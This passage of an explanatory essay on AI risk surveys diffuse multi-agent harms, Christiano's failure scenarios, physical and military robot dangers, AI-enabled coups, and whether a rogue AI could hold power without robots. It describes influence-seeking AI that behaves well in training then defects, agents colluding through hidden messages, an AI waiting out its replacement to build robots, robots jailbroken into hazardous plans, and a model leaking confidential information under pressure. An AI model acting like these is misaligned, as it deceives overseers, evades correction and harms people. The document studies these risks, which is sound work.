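Critch and Russell say that people were able to reverse the damage afterwards, but might not always be able to. People did cancel trades, but a machine stopped the fall by halting trading for five seconds. It could do this because the contracts traded on an exchange with common rules and a mechanism for emergency halts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains why the setting matters by distinguishing agents that all belong to one organization, agents from several organizations under agreed rules, and agents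 that meet on the open internet with no central authority. An organization that owns every agent can stop them all. Under agreed rules it needs the other organizations to cooperate, and on the open internet there may be nobody who can stop the agents.

### General ability made of parts

*Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, extends the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. They think AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents. One agent might search for information, another write code and another handle payments, and together they could do what none could do alone. Most safety research is instead based on the expectation that AGI will arrive as a single system.

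If so, a developer could test every agent, find each one limited and harmless, and still miss the general ability of the group. The proposed remedy borrows from financial markets. Agents would deal with one another inside closed or partly closed digital economies, where designers could set the rules of exchange, audit transactions and track each agent's reputation.

The idea that general ability will come from a patchwork of combined models is still a hypothesis, and developers have already put a great deal of general ability into single models. Firms will probably combine capable models in any case, so the idea may describe what happens after such models arrive better than how they arrive. It also blurs the line between a diffuse process and an agent, because a patchwork of agents that plans and pursues goals would itself be an agent.

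### What experts say about the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the following five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. For each risk they claimed to know about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Multi-agent risks" was one of the 24, and 109 experts claimed expertise in it.

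Multi-agent risks weren't among the five risks that the experts expected to be most severe, but "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or states, and "power centralization" were. The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual, and power centralization an 18% chance. Both can build up through the separate choices of many firms and states, so the experts took diffuse processes more seriously than the ranking of multi-agent risks suggests. To explain why such risks persist, Saeri and colleagues cite an argument much like Kulveit's, that power is spread out today because economies, states and cultures need people.

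The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even if companies and governments took pragmatic precautions. Losses above $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so a crash a tenth the size of the one in 2010 would qualify if prices stayed down. The estimates are therefore weak evidence of how likely people are to permanently lose control. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

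In written comments, the experts disagreed about what kind of risk this is. One called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". Another worried less about a sudden leap by the first AGI than about many systems working together faster than people could follow.

### One author, two scenarios

An account of the danger from AI can include both a diffuse danger and a seizure of power. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, describes both in *What failure looks like* (2019).

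In his first scenario, AI makes people much better at pursuing whatever they can measure. Police can reduce reported crime more easily than actual crime, and a company can raise its customers' satisfaction scores more easily than it can improve their lives. At first, improving the measures also serves the real aims. Later it stops doing so, but by then automated systems pursuing the measures run so much of society that human reasoning can no longer change its direction. People lose control gradually, without any system rebelling.

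In his other scenario, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence. These systems would have a reason to behave well during training, since that is how they get used. They spread through the economy and keep behaving well until there is a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Some of them then stop cooperating, which creates an opening for others, and people cannot recover. The systems in this scenario want power, but they don't need a leader or a shared plan.

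Christiano expects these problems to interact. A society that has handed most of its decisions to systems it doesn't understand would struggle to notice which of them were seeking influence. So the diffuse process might come first and leave people exposed to a takeover.

### Would anybody defend it?

A process that nobody directs may have nobody to defend it, whereas an AI that sought power would have a reason to resist correction. After the flash crash, regulators introduced pauses in the trading of individual shares, and no trading program tried to prevent them. In a similar example from Critch and Russell, small amounts of lead in food do harm too slowly for anyone to notice at a single meal, yet food regulation now largely prevents that harm.

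However, people who profit from a process will often defend it, as oil and tobacco companies did. Critch adds in a forum post that some processes don't need defenders. He calls them "robust agent-agnostic processes" because they continue whichever agents take part. If one company refuses to automate, another takes its customers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process damages the means of correcting it, such as strikes and votes, so people who wait for clear proof of harm may by then have lost the power to act.

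The objection therefore seems strong for fast and visible harms and much weaker for slow ones that begin with real benefits. The Delphi study's estimates may reflect a similar division. The experts estimated that pragmatic precautions would lower the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics to 7%, but from power centralization only to 11%, though the two risks started at nearly the same level. Perhaps they thought it is easier to slow a race than to break up concentrated power. However, different groups of experts rated the two risks, so the four-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, concludes that guardrails on AI models may not be enough for structural problems like these, which may also need competition policy and labour protections.

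### Many agents or one?

Another objection is that the agents may not be separate in any way that matters, and that what looks like a diffuse process is better described as one large agent. If millions of agents run on the same few models, they may all make the same choice without communicating. They might also collude. Reid and colleagues worry that agents could coordinate through messages hidden in ordinary text, and that groups could gain abilities that none of their members has and nobody approved. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents did cooperate in a real attack.

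Copies of a model don't have to share a goal. One copy can bargain for a buyer while another bargains for the seller, and each can do its job well. Shared mistakes don't make the copies a single agent either, since together they can cause a crash that none of them was aiming for.

It may be more useful to ask what would fix the problem. If a flaw in a shared model causes the harm, the developer can correct every copy it still controls, and it makes sense to treat the copies as one system. If competition causes the harm, a better model won't help much. In the example of the two firms, the advisers were already doing exactly what their owners wanted.

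### Who is responsible?

Blaming "the system" can also be convenient for the people who built it. Somebody at the mutual fund company chose a program that ignored the price. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the market on the day of the flash crash and on other days by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. The flash crash is a standard example of harm without a culprit, yet it involved a crime, although how much Sarao contributed to the crash remains disputed.

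Saeri and colleagues use the term "accountability sink" for cases where so many people share responsibility that nobody holds it. The experts they surveyed, however, placed the main responsibility for most of the 24 risks on governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI.

Critch and Russell could reply that their classification guards against using diffuse responsibility as an excuse, because it has a separate type for makers who know about a harm and carry on. Their example is a company whose software learns to create problems between its users that only the company's tools can solve. Employees complain, but the business is profitable and nothing changes. Reid and colleagues likewise try to identify who could act on each risk, and to describe the gap where nobody can.

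The case for a diffuse danger requires only that no one intended the harm; some people may still be to blame for it. In the production web scenario, a manager who automates because the company would otherwise close has done little wrong. A government that could have set the same limits for every company, and did not, is more to blame.

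## The case that robots and drones are the greater or the neglected danger

Most of the dangers described so far begin with software, and robots come in later, if at all. Some researchers think this has led people to neglect robots. Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking launched the Physical AI Safety Institute to bring more researchers into robot safety. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who agree with Häon and Stocking's arguments, are starting Convergent Robotics, a laboratory that will attack AI-controlled robots to find out how they fail. Perlo and colleagues made a similar case in 2025, with more attention to policy.

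These writers all argue that the danger from robots is neglected, which is easier to defend than the claim that robots are more dangerous than software. Alt and colleagues say that advanced robots inherit the risks of language models and add new ones, so a capable robot would be more dangerous than the same model without a body. But one model can serve millions of people online, and there are still few capable robots. The better arguments that robots and drones are the greater danger are about weapons and armies, and they mostly involve people misusing machines that work well.

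Researchers have neglected only part of the danger from robots. Engineers have studied robot safety for decades, mainly to stop robots from hitting people, and Alt and colleagues cite more than a dozen works on robots' weaknesses. They find much less research on what could go wrong on a large scale once robots are skilful and general-purpose. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania robotics laboratory's account of a paper in *Science Robotics*, similarly reports that efforts to align AI with human values have focused almost entirely on chatbots.

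### From a camera image to a movement

Robot developers used to train a separate program for each task, such as climbing stairs or stitching a wound. A robot foundation model is a large model trained to control robots across many tasks. One common design is the vision-language-action model.

1. Developers start with a model that has learned from images and text and can, for example, answer questions about a photograph.
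2. Such a model writes in small units called tokens. The developers take tokens that it hardly ever uses and make them stand for movements.
3. People steer a robot by remote control through many tasks. Each recording pairs an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and the camera images with the movements the person made.
4. The developers train the model further on these recordings until it can predict the movements from the instruction and the images.
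5. When the robot is working, the model looks at a camera image and chooses movement tokens, and the motors carry them out. The camera then takes a new image, and the cycle repeats, often several times a second.

Suppose the robot's hand can move up to 5 cm left or right in one step, and the developers divide that range into 256 parts. Each part covers about 0.4 mm and has its own token. The model also chooses tokens for the other directions, for turning the wrist and for closing the fingers. It builds a movement from these tokens much as a chatbot builds a sentence.

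Other designs add a separate component that produces a short stretch of smooth movement in one step. Many companies also use two models, a language model that makes the plan and an action model that moves the limbs.

### What today's robots can do

By mid-2026, startups developing these models had raised at least $7.9 billion, and startups making general-purpose humanoid robots had raised at least another $10.8 billion. Figure AI, one of the humanoid companies, was valued at $39 billion. These sums reflect what investors expect, which may be well ahead of what the robots can do.

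In published tests under controlled conditions, robot foundation models typically succeed at about 80% to 90% of their tasks. Household jobs have many steps, which gives a robot more chances to fail. A robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would finish a ten-step job only about 35% of the time. It would need 99% reliability at each step to finish nine out of ten such jobs.

Planning is also a problem for robots run by language models. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a tray and no arms, to test planning alone. The models had to find packages, work out which one held butter and deliver it to someone in an office. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people steering the same robot through a web page completed 95%. No model detected that the person waiting for the butter had moved. The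 robot also drove off the edge of some stairs while approaching them to take a photograph meant to warn people about them.

Those models are a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. Still, results like these make a robot uprising in the near future hard to take seriously, and the case for physical AI safety doesn't depend on one. Its supporters worry about robots that pass their tests, sell well and then cause harm in untested situations.

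Writers on the dangers of robots disagree about whether the market will correct the more obvious faults. One view is that it will, because nobody will buy a household robot that fails every fifth time. Alt and colleagues are less sure, noting that machines in British factories of the 1830s cut off many workers' hands and fingers before the law addressed the problem. The difference may lie in who bears the risk, since a family lives with the robot it buys, while a factory owner can buy a machine that injures somebody else.

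### Doing without a human helper

A robot with good enough hands would spare an AI the trouble of finding and keeping human helpers. That would matter most for work that is long, unpleasant or obviously criminal, which people are most likely to refuse or report to the police.

A lawsuit against Google alleges that the company's Gemini chatbot sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy a truck and leave no witnesses. The man reportedly waited for the truck and went home when it didn't arrive. If the allegation is true, he was willing to go, and the plan failed because no truck came. A robot would have waited for the same truck, so the case doesn't show that dependence on a human prevented a disaster, as some people claim. It seems to show how far a chatbot can lead one vulnerable person over a long series of conversations,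 which supports the argument for disembodied danger at least as well as the argument for danger from robots.

People also have some advantages over robots as helpers for an AI. They are everywhere, they can travel, and they can enter most buildings without attracting attention. A robot would have to be in the right place, and its owner might notice that it had gone. Even advocates of physical AI safety think it would currently be easier for an AI to get a person to do something than to control a robot. They expect this to change as companies put capable robots in warehouses, hospitals and power plants, close to things worth damaging.

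### Harm that cannot be undone

Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI into four groups. For each group, they ask how a body changes a danger that software already poses.

| Risk | Examples | What a body adds |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Deliberate attacks, accidents | The system can injure people directly |
| Informational | Spying, misinformation | Cameras and microphones can follow people around their homes |
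| Economic | Lost jobs, inequality, concentrated power | Machines can replace physical labour as well as office work |
| Social | Bias, unclear liability, unhealthy attachment | A peacekeeping robot's biased judgement can injure a passer-by |

Of the risks that robots pose, software shares the physical ones least. Perlo and colleagues concentrate on civilian robots, so their classification barely covers military robots, where the stakes may be highest.

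Developers of online systems can test a program on a copy of its surroundings, make it wait for approval and often reverse what it did. Robot developers can use simulations, but a simulated kitchen always differs from a real one. When a load is falling, there is no time for somebody to approve the robot's next movement, and many physical injuries are permanent. Even stopping can be dangerous, since a drone falls if its motors stop.

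Irreversibility alone doesn't make robots the greater danger, because plenty of online harm is permanent too. Nobody can make leaked medical records secret again, and a cyberattack on a hospital can kill patients. A robot accident, by contrast, usually hurts only the people nearby.

The comparison changes if many robots run the same model, because they share its faults. Suppose a fault injures someone once in every 10,000 days of robot use. A company that tests 100 robots for a month gets 3,000 days of use and has about a 74% chance of never seeing the fault. If it then sells a million robots that people use every day, the fault will injure about 100 people a day until the company corrects it. These numbers are invented, but they show how separate accidents could add up to harm on a large scale without any robot having a harmful goal.

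*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) proposes safeguards that would work even if the AI made a bad decision. A robot could have a physical emergency brake and zones around people that its arms cannot enter. These should prevent many collisions. They would do less to prevent harm in an example from Alt and colleagues, in which a robot hands a knife to a toddler, because the robot touches nobody and the injury comes afterwards. Most useful physical work requires contact, as Alt and colleagues also point out, so a robot that can never come near a person couldn't help someone out of bed.

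### Whether safety training carries over

Chatbot developers train their models to refuse requests that are harmful no matter who makes them. A robot has to detect when something in the room makes an ordinary request dangerous. Barez gives the example of pouring boiling water, where the kettle moves the same way whether a mug or a child's hand is underneath.

Many safety methods inspect words, but a robot's action model may produce only movements, as a series of tokens that each move a hand by a fraction of a millimetre. A filter that looks for dangerous sentences has no text to check. If a separate language model makes the plan, a filter can check that, but a step such as "pour the water" looks harmless even when carrying it out would be dangerous. Turning a language model into a robot model also takes a lot of further training, which can weaken the model's refusals even if the new examples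 are harmless.

Barez and his colleagues tested whether chatbot safeguards work in robots. The robots rejected openly malicious commands, but the researchers still got a range of them to do hazardous things. In one trial, a commercial robot dog identified crowds as the best places for an explosive device. These results are strong evidence that the safeguards were inadequate, but weaker evidence that the robots' bodies were the problem, because people have also bypassed the safeguards of ordinary chatbots. The robots may have inherited the chatbots' weakness.

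In another test, Sharrock and colleagues made the model controlling their robot believe that its battery was low and its charger was broken, and offered a repair in return for confidential information. A laptop on an empty desk showed a document, clearly marked as confidential, about staff who were losing their jobs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 sent a photograph of the screen. OpenAI's GPT-5 declined to share a picture but revealed the location of the open laptop.

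Supporters of physical AI safety take the photograph as a sign that text-based safety training is shallow. Sharrock and colleagues are more careful. They say that Claude may not have understood that the document was confidential, though the result for the laptop's owner is the same either way. Claude described the screen as an email inbox, which suggests that it had trouble reading the image. To show that safety training had failed to carry over, researchers would want to see the same model refuse an equivalent request in a chat window, when it could tell equally well in both cases that the information was confidential.

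Häon, Stocking and other researchers looked inside vision-language-action models and found that concepts from the original training survived and were connected to how the robot behaved. If a robot model still represents something like "fast" or "careful" internally, engineers might be able to find that representation and adjust it. Existing methods for studying language models may provide a starting point, though nobody knows yet how well they work on designs that differ more from language models.

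### A million weapons and a few people

Stuart Russell, who wrote *TASRA* with Critch, makes the best-known argument for treating small armed machines as a danger on the scale of nuclear weapons. In the World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016), he says that autonomous weapons matter mainly because they are scalable, meaning that an attacker can do more damage just by having more of them. A million Kalashnikov rifles can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and an army that size needs more or less a whole country to support it. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to buy and program them.

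Russell develops the argument in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*. A swarm of these weapons could select its victims, such as all the men in a city between certain ages or all the members of an ethnic group. Unlike a nuclear bomb, it would leave the buildings standing. An attacker could also increase the killing from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line at which other countries would feel bound to respond.

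Low success rates keep robots out of people's homes, but they offer much less protection against armed robots, because a machine far too unreliable to look after children can still be reliable enough to kill people. Russell notes that a self-driving car must not make mistakes, while a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough for an army, which can send three if it is worried about failure. If the three fail independently, at least one works 99.2% of the time. The true figure could be lower, since weapons with the same software might all fail for the same reason.

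In his most alarming scenario, which he calls speculative, one shipping container holds a million tiny flying weapons. A large standard container holds about 67 cubic metres, so each weapon would have to fit into a cube about 4 cm wide. The World Economic Forum (2022) said full autonomy then required drones about 50 cm across, because smaller ones could not carry the necessary computing and power. If each of those were 15 cm high, the same container would hold fewer than 2,000. The Forum expected special low-power chips to make much smaller weapons possible. Until then, a million weapons would fill hundreds of containers, and a few people would struggle to buy, hide and launch that many.

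Defenders of these weapons argue that more accurate targeting would spare civilians. Russell answers that this assumes armies would use them the way they use today's remotely piloted drones. If the weapons became cheap, more groups would use them, more often and against different targets, so more civilians could die even if each weapon were more accurate. This seems right about cheap weapons, but it is a weaker reason to worry about expensive ones that only a few armies can afford.

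Russell's argument doesn't depend on an AI having goals of its own, and he thinks a conscious, malicious Skynet was never a real problem. But he mentions that hackers might turn such weapons against their owners, and those hackers could be AIs like the ones Karnofsky describes.

### An army that cannot refuse

People who want to seize a country usually need soldiers, and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet officials who opposed reform sent tanks into Moscow, but members of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

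In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check in three ways, even in established democracies.

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup.
- A few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use its skill at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power.

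Alt and colleagues also think robots could make coups less risky and more likely to succeed. With enough automation, they say, a coup could need the agreement of only a few people at the top, rather than thousands.

The first two routes show why bodies matter. Software can forge orders, spread lies and shut down communications, but people or machines still have to arrest ministers and hold the parliament building. If only people can do that work, they can refuse to do it. The third route begins with software alone, though the plotters would presumably need soldiers or machines by the end.

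Soldiers are not a very dependable safeguard, since they have also carried out many successful coups. A robot army could in principle be safer if it always refused illegal orders. But the robots would need a way to decide which orders were legal, perhaps during a disputed election in which each side claims to be the government. Anyone who could change their software could also make them obey illegal orders. One update might change every robot at once, whereas a plotter has to win over human soldiers more or less unit by unit.

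The arguments from Russell and from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar both concern the number of people needed to use force. They are more convincing than the idea of a robot uprising because they require fewer assumptions. They assume only that the machines are reasonably capable and obedient, and that the people who control them are ruthless, as many people in history have been.

### Learning through a body

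A more speculative reason to pay attention to robots is that they might become the most intelligent AI systems. According to the embodiment hypothesis, a system learns some mental abilities more efficiently if it can sense the physical world and act on it. The usual example is intuitive physics, such as knowing that a glass will slide off a tilted table. Alt and colleagues say that if the hypothesis is true, training on physical tasks could suddenly improve a model's abilities, including on tasks that aren't physical.

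Research on animals gives this some support. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a kind of carousel. One kitten walked and its movement carried the other around in a small basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to guide their movements by sight, while the passengers at first did not put out their paws as a surface approached. The experiment is good evidence that acting matters for learning to move, but it provides little evidence about whether acting matters for learning to plan, argue or write software.

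Language models learned to do much of that from text. Alt and colleagues accept that these models have some understanding of how the world works, but say the models still lack spatial reasoning and intuitive physics. They also acknowledge that researchers hotly debate the role of the body in human thinking.

Sharrock and colleagues' results are a small test of the hypothesis. They tested Gemini ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained especially for reasoning about the physical world, and the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The specialized model succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts (27%), and the general-purpose model in 12 of 30 (40%). This is at most weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the difference could easily be chance and the specialized model may have come from a smaller version of Gemini. The hypothesis also concerns learning by acting, which is not quite the same as extra training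 on robot data.

The hypothesis seems plausible for skills like catching a ball but is unproven for general intelligence. Most of the case for physical AI safety does not depend on it. Alt and colleagues say that strong evidence against it would make them doubt the need for special safety methods inside robot models, but they would still want ways to specify safe behaviour and monitor what robots do.

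### Whether the software is all that matters

Someone could object that a robot is only as dangerous as the software directing it. If so, making AI software safe would also make robots safe, and robot safety would not need a separate field.

There is a good deal of truth in the case for worrying about robots, because general progress in software can make existing robots much easier to use. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked two teams of employees with no expertise in robotics to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude and the other had no AI. On the four programming tasks that both teams completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other took 361. Less than a year later, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the same four tasks by itself in under ten minutes, although Anthropic had made no special effort to improve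 its models at robotics.

Claude still couldn't make the robot dog fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball but then knocked the ball about with poor control. People using a hand controller got the robot to fetch it after some practice, by watching where the ball went and correcting their next push. Most of what Claude did quickly was programming, such as connecting to the camera. Ilie and colleagues say that none of the tasks involved the harder, low-level parts of robot control. So better general software helps with some parts of robotics, but it hasn't yet replaced models trained on movement.

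A stronger version of the objection is that superintelligent language models will eventually solve robotics, including its safety problems. Alt and colleagues reply that robotics is many problems, because different kinds of work need different abilities, and that AI will gain these abilities gradually while robots are already in use. If skilful robots arrive before an AI that can do robotics research without people, people will have to make those robots safe themselves. Nobody knows which will come first, and that uncertainty is a reason to do some of the safety work now.

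Another problem with the objection is that the same software can do very different amounts of damage in different machines. A driving program that misjudges a corner is a nuisance in a toy car but may kill someone in a lorry. Safety researchers who test only the program's answers on a screen would not learn which vehicle it controls or how much harm its mistakes could do.

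## Whether software could hold power without machines to do physical work

An AI that controls no robots still depends on people to power, cool and repair the computers it runs on. Sceptics of an AI takeover argue that software which killed or crippled humanity would therefore destroy its own support. If they are right, an AI that seized power through networks would soon also need machines that could do this work.

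Timothy B. Lee, the journalist behind Understanding AI, doubts that superior intelligence leads automatically to world domination, because controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would start with none of them. Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech argues more broadly in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, that people who fear AGI wrongly assume a machine that calculates better than humans would have unlimited power over them and over nature.

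Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* (2021) describes what "disembodied" AI depends on, including lithium mines, power plants and the badly paid people who label training data. Crawford is concerned with the harm to workers and the environment, and she doesn't argue that this dependence makes a takeover less likely.

If an AI depended on human workers to keep it running, that could protect people in two ways. An AI that planned ahead would avoid killing those workers, and the workers could refuse to keep working. The first protection works only if the AI needs to survive. The risk of losing power next month would not deter a program that caused a disaster by mistake, or one that could reach its goal in a week.

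### How long the hardware would last

Suppose a share f of an AI's chips fails each year and nobody replaces them. After t years, a share (1 − f)^t still works. If we assume f is 9%, 91% of the chips still work after one year and 83% after two, and half are gone in a little over seven years. At 3% a year, losing half the chips would take almost 23 years, and at 20%, about three.

Chip failure alone would shut down an AI only slowly, because it could run fewer copies as the chips wore out. If it started with the 300 million copies in Karnofsky's estimate and lost 9% of them a year, it would still have about 30 million after 24 years. Old chips probably fail faster than new ones, which would shorten this time, but not to a few days.

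Power and cooling would fail much sooner, because all the chips in a building share them. A power failure stops every chip, whereas a broken chip leaves the rest running. If a site depends on 20 pieces of equipment, such as transformers and pumps, and each has a 90% chance of lasting a year without attention, the chance that all 20 last the year is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Real data centres do better than this because they have spares, but the spares run out if nobody restocks them.

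The outside electricity supply is even more fragile. Coal and gas plants need fuel that people extract and deliver, and grid operators have to constantly balance supply and demand. A data centre's batteries usually last for minutes, and its diesel generators typically have enough fuel for a few days. Without cooling, chips overheat and shut down within minutes. An AI that anticipated this might move a small number of copies to sites with solar panels or a hydroelectric dam, where they could run for much longer, but they still couldn't repair anything.

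Cotra, who estimated the computing needs of human-level AI for the report Karnofsky used, compares this upkeep to the constant repair that keeps a body alive. She adds that to grow, an AI population would eventually need new hardware. It would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build the buildings and power stations needed to run them.

### How many people it takes

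Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she and Lee discuss how far off that is. She guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how few people the economy could need before it needed none. Cotra imagines a highly automated economy in which millions of robots do nearly everything and a few thousand people do the rest. Lee thinks it would take far more people, because the remaining work is spread all over the world. Somebody has to climb the telephone pole, crawl under the floor to connect a cable, or be at a particular mine in Chile when the machine there gets stuck. Even if robots did 99% of each of these jobs, people would still have to be nearby to do the rest.

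Machines already do so much physical work that their dependence on people is easy to miss. Cotra uses farming as an example in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Taking away all the tractors and harvesters would probably cut yields by well over 90%, but taking away all the people would cut them by 100%, because the machines would sit idle. She calls the point at which machines could barely keep an industry going by themselves "adequacy", and says no major part of the economy has ever reached it.

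To hold power, software would need practical knowledge as well as machines. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. He points to the thousands of workers in Taiwan who know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on this knowledge, and that a very capable AI could work out the missing parts by trial and error.

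Trial and error takes time in the physical world. In comments on Understanding AI, Lee says that a million fast AIs could design a rocket much sooner than human engineers could, but somebody would still have to build and test it. A simulation would not reveal, for instance, that a supplier had given the wrong specifications for a part. A reader answered that engineers can build a skyscraper without first building several that collapse, and that an AI could stay ahead of people as long as it didn't need too many tests. That seems fair for things that engineers already understand well, but a chip factory that has lost its staff is more like Lee's rocket, because getting it to work would take physical trial and error.

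### Leaving people at work

The simplest reply to the sceptics is that an AI wouldn't have to kill the people it needed for physical work. People already run power stations and replace servers for wages, and most of them never meet whoever is in charge. An AI that had taken power could let them continue, and it could get people to do any extra work by paying, deceiving or coercing them.

A reader of Understanding AI gives the example of an Amazon warehouse, where workers follow a computer's instructions to take items off shelves and pack them. If a rogue AI took over the computer, the workers might not notice. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a whole society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly as they are told. He thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people, though he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

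Karnofsky asks readers of Cold Takes to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization through the internet. He thinks most of us would be worried, and that we should therefore worry about a large set of AIs without bodies. The comparison illustrates how much damage attackers could do from a distance. But the people on the other planet have their own farms and power stations, whereas the AIs would be attacking the society that supplies their electricity. The comparison therefore leaves out the dependence on which sceptics base their case.

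History gives more support to Karnofsky's side, because every human ruler has depended on the people they ruled. Dictators eat food that other people grow, and millions of people who dislike a government still go to work each morning because they need the money or because resisting alone is dangerous.

However, dictators also have police and soldiers. An AI without armed machines would need human enforcers, who could refuse its orders just as soldiers sometimes refuse to carry out a coup. So the reply is strong while most people don't know or don't mind that an AI is in control, but weaker if many want it gone and can tell one another so.

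### Waiting for robots

An AI could try to build its own robots. Writing at Understanding AI, Lee finds this hard to believe, even if the AI has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The staff would notice that they were making killer robots, and some would tell the government. On a remote island, the AI would first have to build a port and an airport, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops could produce small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war. Lee admits that a superintelligent AI might think of something that he can't.

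The AI in the forum post that contrasts Stuxnet with Skynet never has to hide a factory. It advises one company and secretly takes over the systems of rival companies. It then encourages people to build helpful robots, which are profitable and impressive. Rival countries automate their industries and armies for fear of falling behind, perhaps under pressure from a war that the AI has arranged. The AI attacks only when the economy can run without people.

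The post warns of an AI takeover but concedes a good deal to the sceptics. It argues that automating the economy would be much harder than killing people. An AI that killed people before automating the economy would be left with power stations and mines that it couldn't operate.

One commenter concluded from this that governments should regulate the dangerous machines, not intelligence itself. The commenter reasoned that if an AI can destroy humanity only through robot factories, killer drones or laboratories that make viruses, people are safe as long as they control those. Lee similarly would keep AI out of weapons and key infrastructure rather than try to prevent anyone from ever creating a hostile AI.

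This is a sensible conclusion if people can tell which machines are dangerous and will keep controlling them even when that is expensive. In the story, people fail to do either. They hand over the robots because the robots are useful, and by the end the AI controls the screens that would have shown them something was wrong. Most of the machines in the story are also ordinary civilian robots, which a rule about weapons wouldn't cover.

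One of Lee's readers would go further and ban robots with human-level dexterity, arguing that inspectors could see a robot's hands more easily than a hidden wireless connection. The reader accepts that the ban would cost a great deal. A RAND abstract reposted by Climateer Investing (2025) warns that robots combining mobility with skilful hands could create serious weaknesses across society, but it finds no straightforward rule that would limit such robots without also holding back innovation.

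Waiting has risks for the AI as well. Developers replace their models often, sometimes within months. A model that planned to wait 20 years for good robots would have to get through many rounds of replacement, or count on its successors to share its goals. Developers could also catch it while it waited. These risks grow with the length of the wait, which depends on how fast robots can spread.

### How fast robots could multiply

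Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that the wait for machines that can do physical work could be short. An industrial explosion is very rapid growth in which robots and factories build more robots and factories, and Davidson and Hadshar expect it to happen in stages.

1. AI directs human workers, telling them what to do and how. Physical output could rise tenfold within a few years.
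2. Robots replace the workers. With current physical technology, and AI doing all the thinking, a fully automated set of factories could build a copy of itself about once a year.
3. Much smaller machines, working at the scale of molecules, copy themselves faster still.

In the first stage people do the physical work, so Davidson and Hadshar don't assume that an AI needs robots before it can get them.

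Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from standard data on American industry. He calculates that if machines did all the work, the economy could double its output roughly every year, whereas an economy that grows at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, also discuss doubling every week and the limits on natural resources that might prevent it.

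How quickly robots could become numerous depends heavily on the doubling time. A stock of 16,000 robots would reach about 16 million in ten years if it doubled every year, or in ten weeks if it doubled every week.

Robot production today is very uneven. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many robots of each kind the world made in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022.

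| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Research and marketing |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection, security and surveillance |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | Electronics and car factories |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | Various, with a surge for the war in Ukraine |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | Mostly vacuum cleaning |

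The number of humanoid robots is growing fastest, but Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend because it starts from almost nothing and most humanoids can't yet do much useful work. Industrial robots are far more useful and common. Deloitte predicted that the number installed could reach 5.5 million in 2026. But a typical industrial robot stands in one place and relies on people to bring it parts and fix it.

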